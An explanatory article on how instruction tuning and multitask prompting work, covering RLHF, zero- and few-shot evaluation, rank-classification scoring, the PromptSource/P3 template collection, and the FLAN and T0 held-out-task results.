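# Do instruction tuning and multitask prompting let language models follow new instructions?

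## How a language model comes to take instructions

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out requests written in ordinary words. Developers start with a model that can already continue a text and train it further on many instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to produce similar responses. They hope that a model trained to summarise, translate and sort film reviews will also follow an instruction that was not in the training data. Researchers tested this on a large scale in 2021 with the models FLAN and T0, and OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. How far they have succeeded depends on what counts as a new instruction and what counts as following one.

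### Predicting text

In the strict sense, a language model is a system that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "so long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process on the longer text. The model learns to make good predictions during pretraining, when it predicts each next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model.

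This procedure treats instructions like any other text. A base model will still often answer a question, because the web has many quiz pages and lists of frequently asked questions, where answers come right after questions. But a request on a page can also be followed by something other than an answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which the model was given "Translate to French: The small dog" and output "The small dog crossed the road."

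In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a longer example. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to write a short story in French about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing prompts, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is a reasonable continuation because it is in French and keeps to the theme, and a page with one writing exercise probably has others. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, wrote a story in which the frog jumps into a time machine and comes out under a starry sky.

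Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate their point, but they did not hand-pick the outputs. They also found that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting. Another of their examples asks a question about a few lines of code. The GPT-3 output they print is a list of multiple-choice options, but GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, so a base model can follow instructions, though not reliably.

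Newer base models are somewhat better at following instructions. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, remarks that they are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mixture of pretraining data. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) still gave its base model three worked examples before each question, on the grounds that base models do not reliably follow an instruction alone.

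### Training on responses

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Until about 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, on thousands of labelled examples or more. Instruction tuning instead fine-tunes one model on a single dataset of many tasks, each stated in words.

Take an example from Jurafsky and Martin. The instruction asks for a translation from Spanish to English, the material is "No tenía lavandería", and the response is "It didn't have a laundry facility." The instruction and the Spanish sentence serve as context. Training then makes "It" more probable after that context, "didn't" more probable after the context plus "It", and so on to the end of the response. In symbols, training minimises the sum, over the tokens of the response, of

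−log P(token | instruction, material, earlier tokens of the response).

The sum does not include the instruction's tokens. The model still predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but it now practices only what comes after an instruction, not writing further instructions as GPT-3 did in the frog example. People write some of the training pairs by hand. Researchers produce many more by inserting examples from existing datasets into templates, which are texts with gaps for the question and the answer.

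This kind of training needs somebody to write a good response to every instruction. It is often easier to recognise a good response than to write one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits the difference. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. People write responses to a set of prompts, and the developers fine-tune the base model on them in the way just described.
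2. The fine-tuned model generates several responses to the same prompt, and people rank them. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score r. The scores have to predict the rankings: the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is about 0.73.
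3. The fine-tuned model responds to further prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the first model's parameters towards responses that score well. A penalty holds the model near its state after step 1, since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and a long enough search will turn up text that scores highly for bad reasons.

According to Lambert, this recipe was standard for a few years. Developers have since changed most of its parts. Other AI models now provide much of the feedback that people used to give, and a popular variant, direct preference optimisation, does not use a separate reward model. Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft describes a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the response, for instance by verifying the answer to an arithmetic problem or looking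 for a required keyword.

### Testing with and without examples

The usual names for test conditions come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3. In a zero-shot test, the input contains only an instruction and the material to work on. A one-shot test puts one worked example first, and a few-shot test puts several, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments. The examples are only text in the input, and the model's parameters do not change.

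Examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 a great deal. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, it scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. Brown and colleagues point out that zero-shot testing can be unfair even to people, since someone told only to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" has to guess which columns to include. Worked examples show what the task is and what the output should look like, with or without an instruction, so it is hard to tell from a good few-shot score whether the instruction had any effect. Most experiments on instruction tuning are therefore zero-shot.

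### Scoring a choice among options

Many of these experiments, especially the early ones, use questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each option and record the most probable one as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. This method is called rank classification. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used it to test T0.

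In an invented example, the input is "The library shuts at six. Is it open at eight in the evening?" and the options are "yes" and "no". The model gives "yes" a log-probability of −4.6 (a probability of about 0.01) and "no" a log-probability of −3.9 (about 0.02). Since "no" has the higher log-probability, it counts as the model's answer, and the model gets full marks.

Yet the two options together account for only 3% of the probability. The rest is on other continuations, which could well include another question about the library. If the researchers had let this model write, it would probably have produced neither word, but that wouldn't have changed its score. GPT-3 could therefore do well on this kind of test even if it failed the frog test every time.

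Some of the missing 97% may be sensible answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) note in the FLAN paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, that there are many ways of saying yes, and that each can draw probability away from the word "yes" itself. They therefore listed the permitted answers at the end of the input.

Longer options also complicate scoring, because the log-probability of a phrase is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the second option is "it is false" instead of "no", and its three tokens have log-probabilities of −2.7, −0.9 and −1.6. The sum is −5.2, so "yes" ranks higher with −4.6. Dividing by the number of tokens gives "it is false" an average of about −1.7, which ranks it above "yes". Sanh and colleagues used plain sums. Brown and colleagues used averages for most tasks, and so did *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In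 a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) when it tested T0 again. Scores for the same model from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

A language model can pick the right answer from a list of options even when it fails to produce that answer without them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared one small model's multiple-choice marks on hard mathematics problems, with the options printed in the input, with the correctness of the answers it wrote unaided. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two agreed at only 0.26, and 85% of the mismatches were problems that the model got right only when it had options. A model can also learn to pick the right option without seeing the question. After fine-tuning on the options alone, a model picked the right one 83% of the time on a two-option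 version of TruthfulQA.

Scoring by probability can also underrate a model. A common variant puts lettered options in the input and takes the most probable letter as the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that the instruction-tuned model Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% this way on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, but 50.8% when its written answers were marked. Both ways of scoring are still common, according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). Neither works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden, so testers have to mark what those models write.

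### What can be new about an instruction

Suppose developers have tuned a model on several tasks, including classifying film reviews with the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" A later instruction can differ from the training data in at least five ways.

An instruction may be new only in its wording. For example, answering "Would this reviewer tell a friend to buy a ticket?" requires the same judgement as deciding whether the review is positive.

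An instruction may set a new task. If no training dataset dealt with logical relations between sentences, then "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" is new in a stronger sense. How new it is depends on where one task ends and the next begins, and Sanh and colleagues concede that their own grouping of datasets by task is "an imperfect heuristic".

A new instruction may be a user's request, such as "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a stain that was there when I moved in. Write him something firm, but I still need a reference." No research dataset includes this task and there is no reference answer to compare the result with, so people have to judge it.

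The instruction may also reverse a familiar task, as in "Give the label that does not fit this review," or add an unfamiliar constraint, as in "In exactly six words, none containing the letter e, say whether the reviewer liked the film."

### Doing the task and following the instruction

In each of the five cases, we can ask whether the model can do the task at all and whether it does what the instruction says. The answers can differ, as they did with the frog story. GPT-3 could write such a story when prompted carefully, but it did something else when plainly told to write one.

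Newer evidence supports this for large models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave base models and their instruction-tuned versions eight worked examples each and tested them on school mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts succeeded. The base version of LLaMA3-70B solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%, so the base model did not need instruction tuning to solve the problems when it had examples. Small models fit this pattern less well. On a harder set of problems, tuning raised LLaMA3-3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, which seems too large a gain to attribute only to a better grasp of the request.

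A correct answer can also mislead. If the tuned model is shown a glowing film review and asked whether the reviewer would tell a friend to buy a ticket, it may answer with the equivalent of "positive" only because it learned to label film reviews by sentiment, regardless of the instruction. The reversed instruction exposes this, because a model acting from habit would answer "positive" when the instruction calls for "negative". With the six-word constraint, a failure is ambiguous. A model that uses a word containing an e may have ignored the constraint or may be bad at spelling, so the tester has to check separately whether it can identify words that contain an e.

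## PromptSource and new wordings of familiar tasks

A new wording is the mildest of the five kinds of novelty. To test it, researchers need several wordings of the same task and must know which ones the model was trained on. Most research datasets contain inputs and labels but no instructions. In 2021, volunteers in BigScience, a year-long open research project on large language models, began writing hundreds of instructions for these datasets. They built a tool called PromptSource to write them and named the resulting collection the Public Pool of Prompts (P3). T0's training data came from P3.

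### How a template works

*PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) treats a template as a function that takes one dataset entry and returns two texts, the input for the model and the target output. A contributor writes the template once, and a program applies it to every entry. One of the datasets, SNLI, has 570,000 entries, so writing a template is more like programming than labelling data, and one mistake can spoil the whole dataset.

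SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). RTE is a smaller dataset for the same task. In one of its entries, the premise is that nobody has yet found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the hypothesis is that somebody has, and the label is 1.

A label of 0 means that the hypothesis follows, and a label of 1 means that it doesn't. Nothing in the entry itself would tell a language model what to do with it. One of the P3 templates for RTE supplies a question:

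```
{{premise}}
Question: Does this imply that "{{hypothesis}}"? Yes or no?
||| {{answer_choices[label]}}
```

The double braces mark the gaps. The text before the three bars becomes the input, and the text after them becomes the target. The contributor also supplies a list of answer choices, here "Yes" and "No". The program counts from 0, so label 1 means the second choice, "No". The model therefore receives the premise and a question about whether it implies that weapons of mass destruction have been found in Iraq, and it is either trained to answer "No" or tested on whether it does.

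A second template borrows its wording from the GPT-3 paper:

```
{{premise}}
Question: {{hypothesis}} True or False?
||| {{answer_choices[label]}}
```

Its answer choices are "True" and "False", so the same entry now has the target "False".

These two wordings are not quite equivalent. RTE gives label 1 to hypotheses that the premise either contradicts or leaves open. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing the guitar" and the hypothesis is "The man is forty." The premise doesn't imply the hypothesis, so the first template has the right target. But the second template has the target "False", although the man may well be forty. So when a model scores worse on a new wording, part of the reason can be that the wording changed the question.

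Contributors also had to order the answer choices carefully. Two other inference datasets, CB and ANLI, have three labels but number them differently, so the choices had to be "Yes, No, Maybe" for CB and "Yes, Maybe, No" for ANLI. Copying the list from one to the other would have swapped "no" and "maybe" in thousands of examples.

The notation with braces is Jinja, a language originally used to produce web pages. Bach and colleagues first tried ordinary program code, which is flexible but hard for other people to read and analyse. A fixed set of rules would have been easier to analyse, but they could not think of enough rules to cover all the datasets. Jinja is a compromise that lets contributors fill gaps in a template and attach conditions to it. For example, the MRPC dataset contains sentence pairs, only some of which are paraphrases. An instruction to paraphrase the first sentence makes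 sense only if the second is a paraphrase of it, so the template includes a condition that skips the other pairs.

Another addition picks a random item from a list. For example, TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, accepts several forms of the same answer, and a template can pick one of them for each example. This randomness makes the data harder to reproduce from the templates alone, so the project also released the filled-in examples it used for T0, according to BigScience's *Dataset Card for P3*.

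### Who wrote the templates, and under what rules

Contributors worked in five stages. They looked through a dataset and its description, drafted a template while the tool showed them the result on real entries, recorded some information about it, wrote further templates, and submitted the set for other contributors to review. Automatic tests also ran. A reviewer had to judge each template because BigScience wanted different people to write different ones, so it couldn't measure quality by checking whether two people gave the same answer, as a project can with ordinary labelling.

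Each template's metadata includes its name, the origin of its wording, suitable measures of success, the valid answers, and whether the input lists those answers. Another field shows whether the template expresses the task that the dataset's creators intended. Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on both kinds of template but reported test scores only for the intended tasks, because only those scores can be compared with earlier ones.

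The T0 paper counts 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets in P3, an average of 11.7 per dataset, and credits 36 contributors from 24 institutions in 8 countries. It counts each template together with its metadata as one prompt. Bach and colleagues give slightly different figures for January 2022: 2,052 prompts for 170 datasets, by almost 50 people. Many datasets have several subsets with their own templates. The average is 7.6 prompts per subset, of which 5.6 express the intended task.

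According to BigScience, most of the contributors were machine learning researchers or engineers. Anyone whose templates for at least three datasets passed review was credited as an author on the T0 paper. Contributors also took wordings from earlier research, especially for natural language inference. P3 therefore records how specialists phrase research tasks, and its prompts have little in common with everyday writing such as a tenant's message about a deposit.

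The rules were fairly loose, but a template had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. Bach and colleagues ruled out program code in inputs and targets. They wanted the target to hold only the answer, with any opening such as "The answer is" placed in the input. Contributors were to write 5 to 10 or more varied templates per dataset. They were also to list the valid answers in some of the inputs, because models had tended to do worse without such a list in early experiments.

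BigScience excluded datasets in other languages and datasets with potentially harmful content, such as those built from social media posts. It included some datasets about social bias, but only for testing. It removed templates that required counting or numerical indexing. For example, the original data for many reading tasks give the answer as a position in the passage, but the P3 versions have the model copy out the words.

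Contributors did not always follow these rules. One template for PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks, asks for the index of the correct choice and has "1" or "2" as its target. Several templates contain no instruction, so even a model tuned on this collection is trained on some examples that don't tell it what to do. The input of one PIQA template is only a goal, such as boiling butter, and the target is the better way to proceed. One template for HotpotQA, a dataset of complicated factual questions, contains only the question.

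The rules explicitly allowed contributors to reverse a task. A TriviaQA template supplies the answer and has the model guess the question. An app review template supplies a star rating and requests a matching review. For WIQA, a dataset about natural processes, contributors removed the first or last step of a process and asked the model to restore it. One dataset can therefore train a model on several tasks. Sanh and colleagues included these templates for variety and found that they helped.

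### How varied the wordings are

Some of the templates are inventive. One is written from the viewpoint of an administrator of the website Quora who is deciding whether to merge two questions. Another puts "FINAL EXAM" above a question, and a third follows a proposed answer with "Does that sound right?" Sanh and colleagues suggest that this diversity may explain why adding templates helped their model but had almost no effect on FLAN, for which Wei and colleagues used plainer wordings.

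In other datasets, the templates vary less than their number suggests. PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs, has twelve templates, but eight of them form four pairs that differ only in whether the question ends with "Yes or No". Two collections of film reviews, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, share ten templates with nearly identical wording. A researcher who trains a model on IMDB and then tests it on Rotten Tomatoes with P3's templates is giving it new reviews with almost the same instructions it saw in training.

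This makes it harder to say when a wording is new. "Would this reviewer tell a friend to buy a ticket?" looks unlike any question about positive and negative sentiment, and no P3 template for film reviews resembles it. But the Amazon product review templates include one about whether the user would recommend the product, and the app review templates include one about recommending the app to a friend. T0 trained on both. To find out whether a wording is new to a model, a researcher has to search the whole collection, not just the templates for one dataset.

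### Templates with the opposite answer

The collection also contains a few templates that reverse the usual answer. One of the eleven for IMDB adds "This is definitely not a" after the review, and its target is the incorrect label followed by "review." The template selects that label with `answer_choices[1-label]`, which swaps 0 and 1. In one example from a copy of T0's training data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the reviewer thinks that much of a horror film looks fake but greatly admires one scene. The dataset counts the review as positive, so the target is "negative review."

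T0 thus had some practice with a reversed label, but the completed sentence is still true, since a positive review is not a negative one. The model learned to finish a negated statement correctly, which is different from learning to give a wrong answer on request.

Two other templates come closer to that. ARC is a set of school science questions with an easier and a harder part, and each part has a template whose target is every option except the correct one. The metadata mark both templates as departing from the intended task. Sanh and colleagues did not train the main T0 model on ARC, but they included it in the larger training sets for T0+ and T0++.

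Milder reversals occur in ordinary templates. For Amazon reviews, one template asks whether the review is positive and another asks whether it is negative. The questions differ by little more than one word but have opposite answers for any given review.

### What researchers do with the collection

The first use is training. Sanh and colleagues had to keep large datasets from crowding out small ones, since some had a hundred times as many examples as others. They counted any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by the number of its templates, so that additional wordings didn't give it more weight. Bach and colleagues report that Min and colleagues (2021) trained on inputs that combined P3's templates with worked examples, which worked much better than worked examples alone.

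The second use is testing how far a model's score depends on the wording. If a dataset has ten templates, researchers can run the same model ten times, once with each template. Sanh and colleagues report the median of these scores and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half. They did not pick the best wording for each dataset, because finding it would have required labelled examples of the test task, and the test would no longer have been zero-shot.

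They also tried ten RTE templates on GPT-3. One, the wording Brown and colleagues had used, scored 58.8%, compared with 63.5% in the GPT-3 paper. The other nine did roughly as well as guessing, with a median of 53.0%, so a score for a single wording can evidently overstate how well a model does a task.

The interquartile range in this experiment was only 1.3 percentage points because nearly all the scores were at chance level. A narrow range suggests that a model handles different wordings well only if the scores are also high.

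Sanh and colleagues tested T0 on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs for studying stereotypes, using between five and ten templates. T0's median score was 83.8% but its mean was 59.2%, so its scores on the templates below the median must have averaged less than 35%.

The wording of the templates may explain this. In one, the question is whether sentence A illustrates a stereotype, and in another it is whether sentence B illustrates an anti-stereotype. For any given pair, the two questions have opposite correct answers, so a model that always answered "yes" would get, say, 80% on one wording and 20% on the other. Sanh and colleagues don't break the scores down by wording, so this is only a guess. For T0++, the mean and the median were much closer, at 62.7% and 64.4%, and the median was lower than T0's. The high median for T0 is therefore poor evidence that it could recognise stereotypes.

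In a third use, researchers alter the templates. Some translated them, by hand or by machine, to test models in other languages, and a later collection called xP3 also extended P3 to other languages. Others negated them so that they called for an incorrect answer. Because the original and altered templates differ only in the alteration, a difference in score is easier to interpret than one between two unrelated instructions.

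### Whether PromptSource is still alive

The PromptSource software is dormant. Its code was last changed on 23 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. By then, 65 people had made 695 changes. A later Ecosyste.ms record, *promptsource*, shows a full year with no code changes, reported problems or proposed improvements. Contributors who want to write new templates still need Python 3.7, an old version of the language.

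The project still attracts some interest, though. In the same year, 244 users bookmarked it on GitHub and 22 copied it. The installable package had 255 downloads in a month, which is few for a software library. The filled-in examples also remain on Hugging Face. BigScience's *P3* page there gives their number as between 100 million and 1 billion, and its file history shows a conversion to a newer storage format well after the original upload. Researchers can still consult P3 and train on it, but no one is adding the wordings of the past few years. Its material also went into later training mixtures, including the one for Flan-T5, Google's successor to FLAN.

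### How models cope with a new wording

T0's results do not show how much a new wording matters by itself. Sanh and colleagues found that training on more templates per dataset usually narrowed the spread of scores, but they measured this on tasks they had kept out of training. Both the wording and the task were new, so either could have caused a low score.

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) separated the two in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. They asked people who work in language processing to write instructions for more than 80 tasks from widely used benchmarks, and collected 319. They then tested instruction-tuned models, including Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca (a Stanford model trained on machine-written instructions), with both the new instructions and phrasings from the models' training. The material and the correct answers stayed the same.

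The new wordings consistently lowered the scores, sometimes by a large amount. Scores also varied widely among the new wordings, although they were all supposed to mean the same thing. Such wordings can differ in meaning, as the two RTE templates do, and this may explain part of the drop. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because if the new instructions had merely been different questions, some of them should have been easier than the old ones, and the losses would not have been so consistent. It seems more likely that the models had partly learned to respond to particular phrasings.

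Sun and colleagues also proposed adding a soft prompt to the input as a remedy. A soft prompt is a series of adjustable vectors, or lists of numbers, that take the place of words but don't correspond to any. Training adjusts these vectors so that instructions with the same meaning produce similar representations inside the model. The method consistently made the models more robust.

It does depend on somebody knowing which instructions mean the same thing. The two Amazon questions, about whether a review is positive and whether it is negative, look more alike than many true paraphrases do. A model that treated them as equivalent would be very robust to wording but wrong half the time. Users need a model that ignores differences in phrasing when they don't matter and notices them when they do, and a test made up only of paraphrases checks only the first ability.

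In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), Alajrami, Tan and Aletras deliberately damaged the instructions in the training data, for example by shuffling the words or removing stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). They tested the resulting models on intact and damaged versions of three benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Training on damaged instructions improved the scores in some cases.

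This is useful for anyone whose users type carelessly, but it is weaker evidence that the models understood their instructions better. The material in these benchmarks usually makes the task clear, since a mathematics problem without an instruction still looks like something to solve. Many standard lists of stop words also include "not", so a model that learns to manage without stop words may do well on ordinary questions but badly on the few where such a word reverses the answer.

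In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the variation in scores between prompt templates to the way researchers mark the answers. They tested seven language models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks using twelve templates. Scores varied a good deal between templates when answers were marked by rank classification or by programs that look for exact wording. When another language model judged whether each written answer was correct in substance, scores varied substantially less and the ranking of the models became more stable.

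Their explanation is that a new wording often changes how a model phrases its answer without changing the answer itself. For example, a model asked whether a reviewer enjoyed a film might write "They loved it", and a program that accepts only "yes" would count this as an error. P3's templates for film reviews have "They loved it" as the target for one wording and "Yes" for another, so T0 could plausibly show the same effect.

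Hua and colleagues tested newer and mostly stronger models than Sun and colleagues did, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one. Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca may really have been more sensitive to wording. But the newer result does mean that some of the sensitivity reported in older papers, which usually marked answers in these ways, may have come from the marking. A sensible paraphrase is probably a small obstacle for current models on familiar tasks. A tester who wants to be sure should still try several wordings and read some of the answers before counting them as wrong.

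## Tasks held out of training: FLAN, T0 and their successors

A paraphrased instruction still describes the same task. Instruction tuning would be much more useful if it also let models do tasks they weren't trained on, from a description alone. To test this, researchers leave some tasks out of the fine-tuning data and then try the tuned model on them. The conclusions they can draw depend on how much they leave out.

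### Withholding examples, datasets or types of task

The least strict split withholds only individual examples, so a developer tunes a model on some IMDB film reviews and tests it on the rest. A stricter split withholds a whole dataset, so the model trains on IMDB and has to label reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The strictest split withholds a type of task, such as all sentiment data, and is the only one that tests the model on a fully unseen task.

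Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, tried several ways of splitting tasks into training and held-out sets on one small model. They built Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks, from the guidelines that researchers had given crowdworkers (people paid online for small jobs) while creating nine earlier datasets. One task, from the science question dataset QASC, is to write a question about a given fact. They then tuned BART, a 140-million-parameter model, with and without the guidelines in the input.

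| Withheld from training | Score without instructions | Score with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The QASC question-writing task | 20 | 56 |
| Every task from QASC | 37 | 51 |
| Every question-writing task from any dataset | 6 | 17 |

The scores are in ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order. Each row tests different tasks, so the exact gaps between rows mean little. Instructions helped in all three. But BART was trained on twelve other question-writing tasks in the first row and on none in the last. It scored only 17 in the last row, while GPT-3 scored 33 on the same tasks without any of this training. Any of these rows could be cited as evidence that a model "generalises to new tasks".

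### Where FLAN and T0 drew the line

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data contained nothing from any cluster it belonged to. They also left some closely related tasks out of the tuning data, such as paraphrase detection when they tested natural language inference, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is much like deciding whether one follows from the other.

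Wei and colleagues tuned a separate model for each task cluster they tested. A model tuned on everything except natural language inference, for example, can't be used to test translation as an unseen task, because it was trained on translation. The results reported for "FLAN" therefore come from several models, each with a different cluster held out of training.

Sanh and colleagues trained a single T0 model and withheld four types of task from it:

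- natural language inference;
- coreference resolution, which means working out what a pronoun refers to;
- word sense disambiguation, which means deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences;
- sentence completion, which means choosing the likeliest continuation of a text.

T0's developers withheld inference from training partly because most people can do it without being trained to. They also withheld sentence completion because they thought it might be too similar to inference. They kept paraphrase detection in the training data, whereas FLAN excluded it when testing inference, so FLAN's test was stricter in this respect.

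The two papers also define types of task differently. Wei and colleagues have a cluster for commonsense reasoning. Sanh and colleagues object that the datasets under that label range from grade-school science and DIY instructions to American cultural norms and graduate-level theorems. They instead group datasets by format, meaning the input and the required output, though they call this grouping imperfect. Grouping by format can put a quiz question about wet floors in the training data and a half-finished story about somebody slipping on one in the test data, even though both draw on the same knowledge.

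### FLAN's results

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of these reversed the task, such as by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging whether one was positive. The tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as the pretraining.

On unseen tasks, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets, and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best template for each dataset, which the T0 team avoided doing. The choice could matter a great deal, as on the inference dataset CB, where the best template scored 83.9% and the average template 64.1%.

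GPT-3 is also not the ideal comparison, because it differs from FLAN in pretraining as well as tuning. On RTE, GPT-3 scored 63.5%, FLAN's base model LaMDA-PT scored 73.3%, and FLAN averaged 78.3%, so about two thirds of FLAN's lead over GPT-3 existed before any tuning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LaMDA-PT scored 81.0% and FLAN 80.2%. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, tuning raised the score from 41.8% to 77.4%. Wei and colleagues had to word LaMDA-PT's inputs differently, in the style of the GPT-3 paper, because it did badly with instructions, like other base models of the time.

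Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already look like ordinary text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets that can be written as unfinished sentences or paragraphs. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible next sentence, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instructions being largely redundant when the task is to continue a text, which the base model has already learned to do. T0's results give this some support. Its median score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions, but removing them made no real difference on Winogrande, a coreference dataset. Redundancy also doesn't explain FLAN's gain on StoryCloze, where the model chooses the ending of a short story and tuning raised the score from 79.5% to 92.2%.

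FLAN failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish. It may have responded to the name of a language by translating because it was trained on translation data, though one example can't establish that.

### Taking FLAN's training apart

Wei and colleagues then varied the training to see which parts of it mattered.

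"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" withheld the inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering factual questions without a text to consult) clusters, and tuned models on one to seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the withheld tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. The clusters were added in a fixed order, from most datasets to fewest, so the experiment can't show which cluster helped most. In a related test, going from one dataset per cluster to four raised the average by almost 10%. Going from one template per dataset to ten had almost no effect.

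Model size mattered more than Wei and colleagues had expected. They tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved substantially on unseen tasks, but the three smallest got worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning some forty tasks uses up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

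Their last test removed the instructions from the training data to check whether practice on many tasks was enough by itself. One model saw only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs" followed by its French translation. Another also saw a label before each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". On four clusters of unseen tasks, FLAN averaged 55.2, the model trained with labels 47.0 and the one trained on bare inputs 37.3.

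The labels scored higher than FLAN on inference, 60.2 against 56.2, but most of that lead came from CB, which has only 56 test examples. FLAN scored much higher on the other three clusters.

Wei and colleagues tested the bare-input model with instructions because it would otherwise have had no way to identify the task. This put it at a disadvantage, since it had seen no instructions in tuning. The labelled model is a fairer comparison, though even a label contains words like "translation" and "French" that give some information about the task. The difference of about eight points is therefore the gain from full instructions over terse ones. It is good evidence that the wording in the training data helped, but it doesn't show what the model learned from that wording.

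Mishra and colleagues found something similar with BART. Training on more tasks improved its scores on unseen tasks when the input included instructions, but brought no visible benefit without them.

### T0's results

T0 is based on a version of Google's T5 and has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as FLAN. It outperformed the same model without multitask training on all 11 held-out datasets, and it matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times its size, on all but Winogrande and HellaSwag. Sanh and colleagues compared T0's median score over all its templates with GPT-3's score on a single prompt, which they suspect was the best of several. This makes T0's results more impressive than if they had compared its best score with GPT-3's.

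The T0 team also tested T0 and its two extended versions on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a benchmark to which many researchers contributed unusual problems, such as solving logic grid puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. T0 training gave better results than a large untuned model on 13 of them. Because other people devised these tasks, the result depends less on how the team sorted its own datasets.

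T0 did better than FLAN on RTE and CB, about as well on StoryCloze and COPA (which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event), and worse on Winogrande and ANLI. T0++, which is the same size as T0 but trained on more datasets, caught up with FLAN on Winogrande and ANLI. But only inference and BIG-bench were held out of its training, so its Winogrande score doesn't measure performance on an unseen type of task.

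Sanh and colleagues also varied the number of templates per dataset and the number of datasets. With no templates, the model is simply the base model. One template per dataset was enough to raise the scores on held-out tasks substantially, but it didn't reliably narrow the spread between test wordings. Further additions had these effects:

| Change in the training data | Median rose | Spread narrowed |
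|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5.7 templates per dataset | 8 of 11 datasets | 7 of 11 datasets |
| From 5.7 to 8.03 templates per dataset | 9 of 11 datasets | 8 of 11 datasets |
| From 39 to 49 training datasets | 5 of 5 datasets | 1 of 5 datasets |
| From 49 to 55 training datasets | 5 of 5 datasets | 2 of 5 datasets |

Training on more datasets made T0 better at unseen tasks, but its performance still varied as much with the wording of the prompt. For ANLI, Sanh and colleagues explain that some templates always did badly, so the spread widened when the others improved. Using more templates per dataset seems to have both raised performance and reduced the spread, although the evidence on spread is thin. The spread narrowed on seven of eleven datasets, and a fair coin tossed eleven times comes up heads at least seven times in about 27% of cases.

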